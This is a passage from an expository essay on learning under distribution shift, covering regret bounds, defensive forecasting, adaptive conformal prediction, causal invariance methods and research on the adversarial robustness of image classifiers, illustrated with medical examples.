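If the best of the 1,000 rules errs on 40% of scans, the hospital is guaranteed an error rate of at most 41.9%. Perdomo and Recht emphasise that forecasts with low regret are "only as good as the baseline they are compared to", and that nobody can know in advance whether the baseline will be good. The i.i.d. guarantee doesn't ensure that the best model is good either, but it lets the hospital estimate the error rate on future scans from the training data, whereas low regret over 10,000 scans implies nothing about the next one.

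In the block sequence, suppose the only rules are "always portable" and "never portable". After 10,000 scans, the better of the two has been wrong 45% of the time. Adding the rule "the same as last time" reduces the best error rate to about 0.1%, and it raises the bound only a little because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. The error rate therefore depends largely on whether someone thought to include the right rule.

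Regret can also mislead when an attacker responds to the learner. It compares the hospital's performance with that of a fixed rule on the scans the attacker submitted, which were aimed at the hospital's changing mixture of rules. If the hospital had used the fixed rule from the start, the attacker would have targeted that rule instead, and it might have done much worse.

### Threshold rules and smoothed opponents

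The regret bound covers a finite list of rules, and dropping the distribution weakens the guarantee much more if the list is infinite. Take again the rules that label scans "tumour" below some cut-off between 0 and 1 and "healthy" above it, and suppose one cut-off is right for every scan. With 10,000 i.i.d. training scans, the learner places its cut-off anywhere between the highest tumour scan and the lowest healthy scan. A new scan can cause a mistake only if it falls between those two, and it is then the highest tumour scan or the lowest healthy scan of all 10,001. All 10,001 scans are equally likely to hold each of these positions, so the expected error rate is at most 2/10,001, or about 0.02%.

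A free opponent can make the same rules impossible to learn. It first presents the input 0.5 and tosses a coin for the label. If the label is "tumour", the cut-off must be higher, so the opponent presents 0.75 next. Otherwise it presents 0.25. It keeps choosing the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still be. Every learner is wrong half the time on average, but after 10,000 rounds some cut-off still fits all the labels, so the expected regret is 5,000 mistakes.

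The opponent needs inputs of unlimited precision to do this. If each input is a 16-bit number, there are only 65,537 different cut-offs, and the bound for finite lists limits regret to 2.4 points a round. The bound is weaker for richer rules. A linear rule with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^160,000 versions, which raises the bound to more than 200 points a round.

Theorists also study a middle case, the smoothed opponent, which must draw each input from a distribution that is not too concentrated. For instance, the limit might be that no event can be more than 30 times as likely as it is under the uniform distribution. The opponent can change the distribution each round in response to everything that has happened, and can still choose any labels.

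This helps because the learner can divide the range from 0 to 1 into 300,000 equal cells and use only the cut-offs at their edges, with little loss. Moving the best cut-off to the nearest edge changes the answer only for inputs in one cell. An input lands in any given cell with a probability of at most 30/300,000, or 1 in 10,000, so over 10,000 rounds each cell receives at most one input on average. The chance that at least one cell receives 12 or more is below 0.1%. The restriction to edges therefore almost certainly adds no more than 11 mistakes, or about 0.1 points a round, and the weighting method adds 2.5 points. The total regret is about 2.6 points a round, compared with 50 against the free opponent.

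A limit of this kind excludes scans from a new make of scanner, as in distributionally robust optimisation, and it also excludes an attacker who sets each pixel exactly. The middle case makes learning possible again by reintroducing a fixed distribution, but only as a reference that limits the opponent.

### Defensive forecasting

In Shafer and Vovk's game, Skeptic's bets test the forecasts. Vovk and colleagues turned this around and used the tests to produce the forecasts. Suppose Skeptic has to announce, before each forecast, a stake S(p) for every probability p that Forecaster might name, and S changes continuously with p. Forecaster can then prevent Skeptic's capital from ever growing:

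- If S(p) is zero for some p, Forecaster names that p, and Skeptic bets nothing.
- If S(p) is always positive, Forecaster names 1. The outcome cannot exceed 1, so Skeptic can't win.
- If S(p) is always negative, Forecaster names 0, and again Skeptic can't win.

One of these cases always applies, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. Any law of probability that corresponds to a continuous betting strategy therefore gives a forecasting method that obeys the law on every possible sequence.

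Perdomo and Recht's first example shows how little such a law may require. Forecaster tries to make the average forecast match the average outcome. It keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, and forecasts 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise, which amounts to repeating the last outcome. After 10,000 rounds, the two averages differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, whatever the data. But if portable and ordinary scans strictly alternated, every forecast after the first would be wrong.

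A stricter test is calibration, which requires that about 30% of the scans given a 30% chance of showing a tumour actually show one. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that an opponent can defeat any fixed forecasting method by choosing outcome 1 whenever the forecast is below 50% and 0 otherwise. Against this opponent, Vovk and colleagues' method produces forecasts that approach 50%. A continuous test can't separate forecasts just below 50% from those just above, although an exact test could. Perdomo and Recht describe another solution, in which the forecaster randomly rounds each forecast up or down to a nearby value on a grid, so the opponent doesn't know which side of 50% it will fall on.

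Vovk and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule that uses the share of ones so far. After the change to zeros, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas the share of ones so far would still be about 25% at the end of the zeros. When the ones began, the forecasts rose but paused around 50%.

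These methods also work on i.i.d. data. Perdomo and Recht run the forecaster once through n training examples, which produces n prediction rules, and pick one of these at random for each new case. If the data are i.i.d., the expected loss exceeds that of the best rule on the list by no more than the average regret. For squared error, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A learner can therefore guard against adversarial data without losing much accuracy if the data turn out to be i.i.d.

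### Adaptive conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For example, a classifier can score how badly each diagnosis fits a scan. The method then keeps every diagnosis whose score is at or below the 90th percentile of the scores that the true diagnoses received on a separate set of old scans. If the old and new scans are exchangeable, the score of the new scan's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the old scores, so the set contains the true diagnosis about 90% of the time. After a distribution shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the guarantee fails.

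Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, repair the method by adjusting the level after each scan. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%, and let αₜ be the level used for scan t. A lower level gives larger sets. After each diagnosis,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise. With the step size γ = 0.005 that they use, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits balance one miss.

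The level can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the set includes every diagnosis, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. Above 1 the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. But the change in the level since the start is γ times the sum of all the differences α − errₜ, so this sum must stay small too. Dividing it by the number of scans T gives

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

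For 10,000 scans and a starting level of 10%, the bound is 1.8 percentage points. For 1,000 scans it is 18 points, which is too wide to be useful. A larger step would shrink the bound but make the set sizes fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. For four of them, the version with a fixed level clearly failed at times, for instance on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing. It also performed well on the other eight stocks.

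The guarantee is an average over time, so if 30% of scans were portable, the sets could miss 5% of ordinary scans and 22% of portable ones and still roughly meet the 10% target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one for this reason. It lists several extensions, including further work by Gibbs and Candès, who returned to the problem in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022).

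Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster can even meet such a target without looking at any data. In the hospital's case, the forecaster could list every possible diagnosis for nine scans and none for the tenth, and repeat this for ever. The miss rate would be exactly 10%, but the sets would be useless. They therefore recommend requiring the right coverage within many groups at once, such as each type of scanner. They give an algorithm that achieves this on average for quantities such as the size of a tumour. This algorithm too works only against a partly restricted opponent, who must draw each outcome from a distribution without sharp spikes.

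### The need for feedback

Defensive forecasting corrects its past errors, and adaptive conformal prediction adjusts its level after each hit or miss, so both need the true diagnosis. Without any diagnoses from the second hospital, they, like every other learner, cannot distinguish between two opposite labellings of the new scans. The forecaster that ignores the data avoids this problem only because its sets contain no information about the patient.

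Late feedback also limits the protection. If diagnoses arrive 500 scans after the prediction, a sudden change can make 500 predictions unreliable before the method begins to respond. Feedback can also be incomplete, because hospitals mostly order biopsies when a scan looks suspicious. If half of all misses are never discovered and the hospital records them as hits, adaptive conformal prediction will bring the recorded miss rate to 10%, while the true rate is 20%.

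## The view that causal knowledge is what is missing

Single distributions, credal sets and betting forecasts all describe what a hospital might observe. Judea Pearl, Bernhard Schölkopf, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann have argued in different ways that a learner also needs to know what causes what. On this view, a distribution shift usually results from an intervention, a change to part of the process that produces the data, such as a new scanner or treatment policy. Even a complete description of past observations does not determine what an intervention will do.

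### Opposite causes, identical data

Suppose half the patients on a ward take a certain drug and half feel nauseous. Ninety percent of the patients either take the drug and feel nauseous or do neither. A second ward with similar patients plans to give everyone the drug. How many of them will feel nauseous?

The drug might cause the nausea. In that case, half of the patients take it for unrelated reasons, and it raises their chance of nausea from 10% to 90%. Alternatively, half of the patients might already be nauseous, and doctors might prescribe the drug as a useless remedy to 90% of them and to 10% of the others. Either way, 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of patients take the drug and feel nauseous, 45% do neither, 5% only take the drug and 5% only feel nauseous. The first ward's records follow the same distribution in both cases, but the effects of an intervention differ.

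| | Drug causes nausea | Nausea leads to prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Share nauseous among patients on the drug, first ward | 90% | 90% |
| Share nauseous if everyone receives the drug | 90% | 50% |
| Share on the drug if something else makes everyone nauseous | 50% | 90% |

A small experiment would show whether the drug causes the nausea, which even unlimited records cannot show. Doctors could give the drug to 100 patients picked at random. About 90 would feel nauseous if the drug is the cause, and about 50 if it is not.

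*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation reveals about another, intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Information from one level is not enough to answer questions from a higher one, "regardless of how big the data". *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) notes a formal version of this limit, the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

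Someone who uses a prior or a credal set still has to supply the causal explanations, because they do not follow from the distribution of the records. A Bayesian who gives each explanation a probability of 50% expects 70% of the second ward to feel nauseous. The first ward's records will never change that forecast, because they are equally probable under both explanations. A credal set can include both explanations and give a range from 50% to 90%.

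The example also shows that covariate shift is a causal assumption. If the drug causes nausea, giving it to everyone changes P(x) and leaves P(y | x) at 90%. If nausea leads to the prescription, the same policy lowers P(y | x) to 50%, which is a concept shift. Without nausea reports from the second ward, the staff can't tell which shift has occurred, because in both cases they see only that everyone takes the drug.

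For medical images, the causal direction between image and label can depend on where the label comes from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) contrasts labels that people assign by looking at an image with labels such as the result of a tumour biopsy. A radiologist's label is an effect of the scan, so the relation between them should stay the same wherever radiologists read scans the same way. A tumour is a cause of the scan's appearance, so P(y | x), the probability of a tumour given the scan, may change when tumours become more common.

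### Finding causes from several environments

Data from several environments can reveal a causal direction that data from one environment cannot. Suppose nausea leads to the prescription, and on a third ward 80% of patients feel nauseous. Doctors still give the drug to 90% of nauseous patients and 10% of the others, so only the share of nauseous patients has changed. Someone who assumed that the drug causes nausea would have to explain three changes: the share of patients on the drug has risen from 50% to 74%, the share of nauseous patients among those on the drug from 90% to 97%, and the share among those not on it from 10% to 31%.

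In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues propose that real distribution shifts usually change only a few causal mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) presents a method that identifies the whole causal structure with high probability if this hypothesis holds.

A learner that only needs to predict one variable may not need the whole causal structure. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, look for models that predict equally well in every environment. A model that uses the direct causes of the label should pass this test, as long as no intervention changes how those causes produce the label. Their method keeps every model that passes, and with high probability the causal model is among them.

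Arjovsky and colleagues give an example of this, recast here in medical terms. A patient's exposure to a toxin has variance σ². Tumour size equals exposure plus noise that also has variance σ², and a blood marker equals tumour size plus noise with variance 1. One hospital has σ² = 10 and another has σ² = 20, and each fits a linear rule to predict tumour size.

| Inputs | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
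|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| Marker | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Exposure and marker | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the rule based on exposure, the cause, is the same at both hospitals, and it is by far the least accurate. But if a third hospital's laboratory reported every marker value 100 units too high, the first hospital's two-input rule would overestimate tumour sizes by about 91 units, while the exposure rule's estimates would not change.

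Minimising the worst-case risk over the two hospitals would favour the marker over the exposure rule, because Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the two risks. The exposure rule is the best choice only if the set of possible distributions includes arbitrarily large interventions on the marker. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) treats causality as a risk minimisation problem with a matching kind of robustness. The causal view overlaps with the worst-case view, but uses causal knowledge to decide which distributions to prepare for.

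### Invariant risk minimisation

Images lack ready-made variables such as exposure, and single pixels are not plausible causes of a diagnosis. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), therefore tries to learn suitable features. It looks for a representation Φ of the image such that the same classifier w on top of it is the best one in every training environment:

minimise the sum of L_e(w∘Φ) over environments e, where w minimises L_e(w∘Φ) in each e

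This is hard to compute, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty. The penalty is large if rescaling the model's output would lower the risk in some environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on coloured MNIST digits. The task was to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a model that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

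| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when IRM fails. In its model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies. When the image is a linear function of the features, IRM finds the invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

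For example, suppose that brightness and contrast average 1 and 3 on tumour scans at one hospital, and 3 and 1 at another. On healthy scans the averages have the opposite signs, and the noise is the same everywhere. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 on tumour scans at both hospitals, so IRM can treat it as invariant. IRM will even choose a model that uses the sum over one that doesn't, because the extra information lowers the risk. At a new hospital where both features average −2 on tumour scans, the sum gives the wrong diagnosis. Training on a third hospital where both average 1 would have ruled out the sum and every other combination of the two features. Two training environments may have been enough for Coloured MNIST because it has only one misleading feature.

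With non-linear models, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on nearly all the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, it could differ from the invariant predictor on fewer than one in 30 trillion training scans. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like ERM, and is almost always wrong if the misleading correlations reverse. They conclude that IRM generalises only when the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM would do about as well.

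### A test of causal features

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), avoided the problem of learning causal features by choosing them from existing research. They used 16 prediction tasks with data in tables, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had separate domains for training and testing. For each, they compared models trained on three sets of features:

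- causal features, which almost certainly influence the outcome and are unlikely to be effects of it
- "arguably causal" features, a larger set that also includes plausible causes and features that may be both cause and effect
- all available features

In the diabetes prediction task, where the domains were racial groups, 4 of the 25 features were causal, including education and past smoking. Another 13, such as obesity, were only arguably causal, and 6, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

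After training 42,000 models, they found that using all the features gave the highest accuracy in both old and new domains in all 16 tasks, up to sampling error. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for causal features, and in seven tasks it was significantly larger. In seven tasks, models trained on causal features often did little more than predict the most common outcome. Adding features that were probably effects of the outcome improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. IRM and four related methods never beat standard models trained on arguably causal features in the eight tasks where these methods could be run.

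The researchers could have misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models on altered feature sets. The results held except in one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. In that task, removing the skill being tested from the features improved accuracy in the new domain, although the skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly.

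Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the causal assumptions did not hold in these data. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many "causal" features, such as birthplace in the income task, had some of the most unstable relations to the outcome, while many non-causal features were stable. They suggest that the classification was wrong or that unmeasured causes interfered. They also present a simulation in which causal features predict better because the effect of the other features changes sign. However, their formula also generates the outcome from those other features, so one could equally call them causes with an unstable effect.

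Nastl and Hardt question how often the theory's assumptions hold, not the theory itself. They point out that social scientists don't expect causal relationships to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. Causal features are also optimal only against very large interventions. Under milder shifts, the blood marker in the earlier example would still be worth using. The study is therefore good evidence against restricting a model to known causes by default, but weaker evidence about rare, drastic shifts.

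Causal knowledge can still help a hospital that has a few labelled cases from the new population. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in populations with different skin tones, and nobody knows whether the other does. A model that uses only the causes is safe, but adding the other symptom improves the predictions if that symptom is stable across populations. The learner trains both models on the old data and uses the new cases to choose between them.

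For linear regression, they prove that in favourable conditions the number of labelled new cases needed falls from about d/ε to about d. Here d is the number of features and ε is the acceptable excess error. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. But if the candidate models' risks differ by only Δ, no method can reliably pick the better one with far fewer than 1/Δ new cases. Larger shifts tend to make Δ larger, so causal knowledge helps most when the populations differ most.

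### Adding interventions to Kolmogorov's axioms

Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, keep Kolmogorov's probability space and add what it leaves out. Their "causal space" has a causal kernel for every group of variables. Given values for those variables, the kernel specifies the probability of every event after someone sets the variables to those values. There are two new axioms:

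1. Setting no variables leaves the original probabilities unchanged.
2. If someone sets a variable to a value, it has that value with certainty.

The two explanations of the nausea correspond to two causal spaces with the same probability measure. When someone puts a patient on the drug, the kernel gives nausea a probability of 0.9 in one space and 0.5 in the other. To predict the effect of a policy, one averages the kernel over the values that the policy assigns. If the ward gives the drug to a random 70% of patients, the share who feel nauseous is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% if the drug is the cause, and 50% otherwise.

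Park and colleagues give an example with altitude and temperature. Places average 1,000 metres in altitude and 10°C in temperature, and higher places are colder. Observing a temperature of 11°C at a place lowers its expected altitude to 985 metres, but heating a place to 11°C leaves its expected altitude at 1,000 metres.

Each kernel is made up of ordinary probability measures, so causal spaces keep all of Kolmogorov's system. They also handle feedback loops and processes in continuous time without special assumptions, unlike the more common structural causal models, which describe each variable by an equation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) extends them to Pearl's third level. But the new axioms do not determine the kernels, just as Kolmogorov's axioms do not determine which measure suits a problem. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) had already shown, with a different definition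 of causal space, that one probability space is generally compatible with several causal spaces.

### Whether a robust agent must know causes

Richens and Everitt prove that a model needs causal knowledge to adapt to a large enough range of shifts. They consider an agent that makes a decision after an intervention has changed its environment, knowing what the intervention was but unable to retrain. If the agent's decisions are optimal after every intervention in a certain large class, an observer can use those decisions alone to work out the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward.

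The proof uses the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent bets on whether a patient feels nauseous, without seeing the patient, and wins $1 if it is right. Each patient receives the drug with probability q, and otherwise receives a treatment that always removes nausea. If the drug causes nausea, the chance of nausea is 0.9q, so the best bet switches from "no nausea" to "nausea" when q passes 56%. If the drug has no effect, the chance is 0.5q, so the agent never has a reason to switch. The switching point therefore shows whether the drug causes nausea and how often.

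The result also covers nearly optimal agents. An agent whose expected winnings are always within 10 cents of the best possible might switch anywhere between 50% and 61%. An observer could then conclude that the drug causes nausea in 82% to 100% of patients. When the agent's shortfall is small, the error in the recovered causal model grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such intervention.

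The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well after every "local" intervention, which changes a variable's value without regard to the other variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. This includes interventions on variables that the agent cannot observe.
- Some change in the environment must alter the best decision.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that its reward depends on. This fits diagnosis but not treatment.
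- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions.

Few real systems face such a wide range of shifts, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer of them to have learned only part of the causal model. Some shifts, such as those that add new variables or change which patients enter the data, are also not naturally described as interventions. "Learned a causal model" means that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. The theorem does not imply that the agent stores this information in any recognisable form.

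Later work cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) relaxes the third condition, extending the result to tasks in which the agent's decisions affect its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* also concludes that if good performance across these shifts requires a causal model, no training method can achieve it from data compatible with several causal models without further assumptions. The first ward's records are such data, so no algorithm could learn from them alone how to predict nausea under every new drug policy.

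## Are adversarial examples a problem of ignorance?

Manchingal and colleagues count adversarial inputs among the failures that a better treatment of epistemic uncertainty should reduce. This makes sense if attacks succeed because the classifier lacks knowledge. More data should then make it harder to fool, and an accurate measure of its ignorance should at least warn the user. If attacks have some other cause, a richer theory of uncertainty will not remove that cause.

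In the example with 10,000 weak features, the distribution is fully known and an attacker still defeats the best possible classifier for it. Ignorance therefore cannot be the cause in that example, although a small change to the example would make it the only cause.

### An example where more data helps

In the original example, each feature averages 0.05 on tumour scans and −0.05 on healthy ones, so an attacker who moves every feature by 0.1 can swap the two classes. Suppose the averages are 0.2 and −0.2 instead, with the same noise. After the same attack, each feature of a tumour scan still averages 0.1, so a classifier that adds up all the features is almost never wrong.

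Now suppose some features are higher on tumour scans and others are lower, and the learner has to infer which are which from labelled scans. A simple method is to reverse the sign of every feature on the healthy scans, average each feature over all the scans, and use these averages as weights.

| Labelled scans | Error rate without attack | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | over 99.9% |
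| 5 | practically 0 | 44% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.5% |
| 20 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With a single labelled scan, each weight is mostly noise. On an unaltered scan, the errors in the 10,000 weights largely cancel out, but an attacker can make them add up by moving every feature against its weight. Averaging more scans reduces the errors until the attack no longer works.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that no learning method can avoid this cost. They study Gaussian data of the same kind, with the noise set so that one labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the number of examples needed for robustness is

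ε²√d

where d is the number of features and ε is the size of the attack relative to a typical feature average. With too few examples, every learner's expected error rate under attack is close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The proof concerns what can be inferred from a few examples, when the estimate of each feature's average is still smaller than the change an attacker can make to that feature. Given the training data, the next tumour scan follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the estimate, and the next healthy scan follows one centred on its negative. An attacker who subtracts the estimate from tumour scans and adds it to healthy ones gives both classes the same distribution. This attack depends only on the training data and shifts every scan in a class by the same amount, so the theorem also covers a distribution shift in which the averages at a new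 hospital differ by that amount.

Knowing what values the features can take can replace some of the data. Schmidt and colleagues also consider features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each altered feature back to +1 or −1 needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. A similar step reduced the data needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

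Their experiments on photographs also suggest a lack of data. Under attack, a network trained to resist attacks classified all of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47% of new images. It classified about 87% of new images correctly when they were unaltered. On a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than accuracy under attack did.

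### Robust accuracy since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. If a stronger attack is known to reduce a classifier's score further, the leaderboard lists the lower score. On CIFAR-10, attackers may change each pixel by up to 8/255. An undefended network scores 94.8% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The table lists some defended networks as of April 2026.

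| Year | Synthetic training images | Ordinary accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.6% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks and training methods also changed, so the extra images do not explain the whole improvement. Some scores fell when researchers tried harder to break the networks. One network scored 75.3% on AutoAttack but 73.1% under a stronger attack, which puts it below the 2024 network in the table. Another network's score fell from 71.3% to 64.2%.

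Progress is slower on harder tasks. The best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, is 42.7% according to RobustBench. On ImageNet, the highest AutoAttack score is 62.1%, even though attackers may change each pixel by only half as much as on CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

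Bunzel also found that the defended networks have lower ordinary accuracy than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. If training against attacks only filled gaps in a network's knowledge, one would expect ordinary accuracy to rise or stay the same.

### How far more data and computation could go

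The 2024 network in the table comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results with a formula. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. More parameters and images shrink the first two terms, but E remains. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%.

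Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate extends the trend far beyond the data and assumes that training methods don't improve.

Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. On average, they got about 64% of them right, compared with nearly 90% of the unaltered versions. Assuming they would also have been right about every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. But the attack targeted the network, so this figure does not measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

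Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. As in the original 10,000-feature example, the attack had moved the image into another class, so more knowledge would not recover the old label. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The remaining 17-point gap shows that many images that fool the network still contain enough information to be classified correctly.

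*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks succeed about 13 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in a network's parameters. However, this figure averages over random changes, masks and corrupted images, so it is better evidence about accidental damage than about an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

### Features that people do not see

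Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because of what they have correctly learned. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the most damaging allowed change δ:

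E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A weak feature in the original 10,000-feature example is useful but not robust, because the attack changes its average agreement with the label from 0.05 to −0.05. Ordinary training can produce a model that relies on such features, since they improve accuracy on unaltered images.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful features of this kind by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that people recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

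| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class always changed to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the version with fixed changes, a network that relied only on what people see would learn to call every dog a cat and would get every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from patterns that the small alterations introduced and that also occur in ordinary photographs of the class. If the alterations had only exploited accidental flaws in the first network, a new network could not have learned anything useful from them.

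They also removed information from the training images, rebuilding them to keep mainly the features that a robustly trained network uses, and then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. This network performed well on unaltered test images and was much more robust than a normally trained one. That is hard to explain if a lack of information causes the vulnerability.

Ilyas and colleagues support the same conclusion with a theoretical example, in which two classes have Gaussian distributions and a model has learned both exactly. An attacker can still badly mislead the model by changing inputs along directions in which the data hardly vary, because a change that is small in pixels is large compared with the natural variation. Training against attacks makes the model more robust by replacing its exact description of the data with a less accurate one, in which the data vary more in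 those directions.

Other researchers questioned how much the experiments prove. Gabriel Goh found that some visible features had leaked into the version with random labels, enough to produce a small amount of accuracy. This leakage cannot explain the results of the version with fixed changes, where visible features indicate the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of network weights. The results of Ilyas and colleagues show that useful but fragile features are one cause of vulnerability, and they accept that it can have others.

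The network arguably still lacks information about which features people consider meaningful, and Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust models will need human assumptions built into their training. But this ignorance is not uncertainty about the distribution of images, since more photographs from the same source would only confirm that the fragile features predict the label.

### Robust rules that are hard to find

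A learner might also have all the information it needs but be unable to use it in a reasonable time. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) prove that for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner can find one from relatively few examples, though the search may take exponential time. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result, since a number of examples that grows with √d still counts as few.

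They then construct a task that a simple linear classifier solves on unaltered inputs. A robust classifier exists, and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but no efficient statistical query algorithm can find it. Such algorithms learn from approximate averages over the data instead of from individual examples, and many standard training methods work this way. The proof does not depend on an unproved conjecture about which problems are hard to compute, but it leaves open whether other kinds of algorithm could find the robust classifier. Nobody has shown that natural images resemble the constructed task.

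The synthetic images in the leaderboard results give some indirect support to a computational explanation. The generators that produced them learned from CIFAR-10 itself, so the new images add no observations beyond the original photographs. If 300 million of them help a network resist attacks, the original data already contained some useful information that ordinary training failed to extract. Part of the gain may instead come from assumptions about images that researchers built into the generators.

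### Whether measures of uncertainty detect attacks

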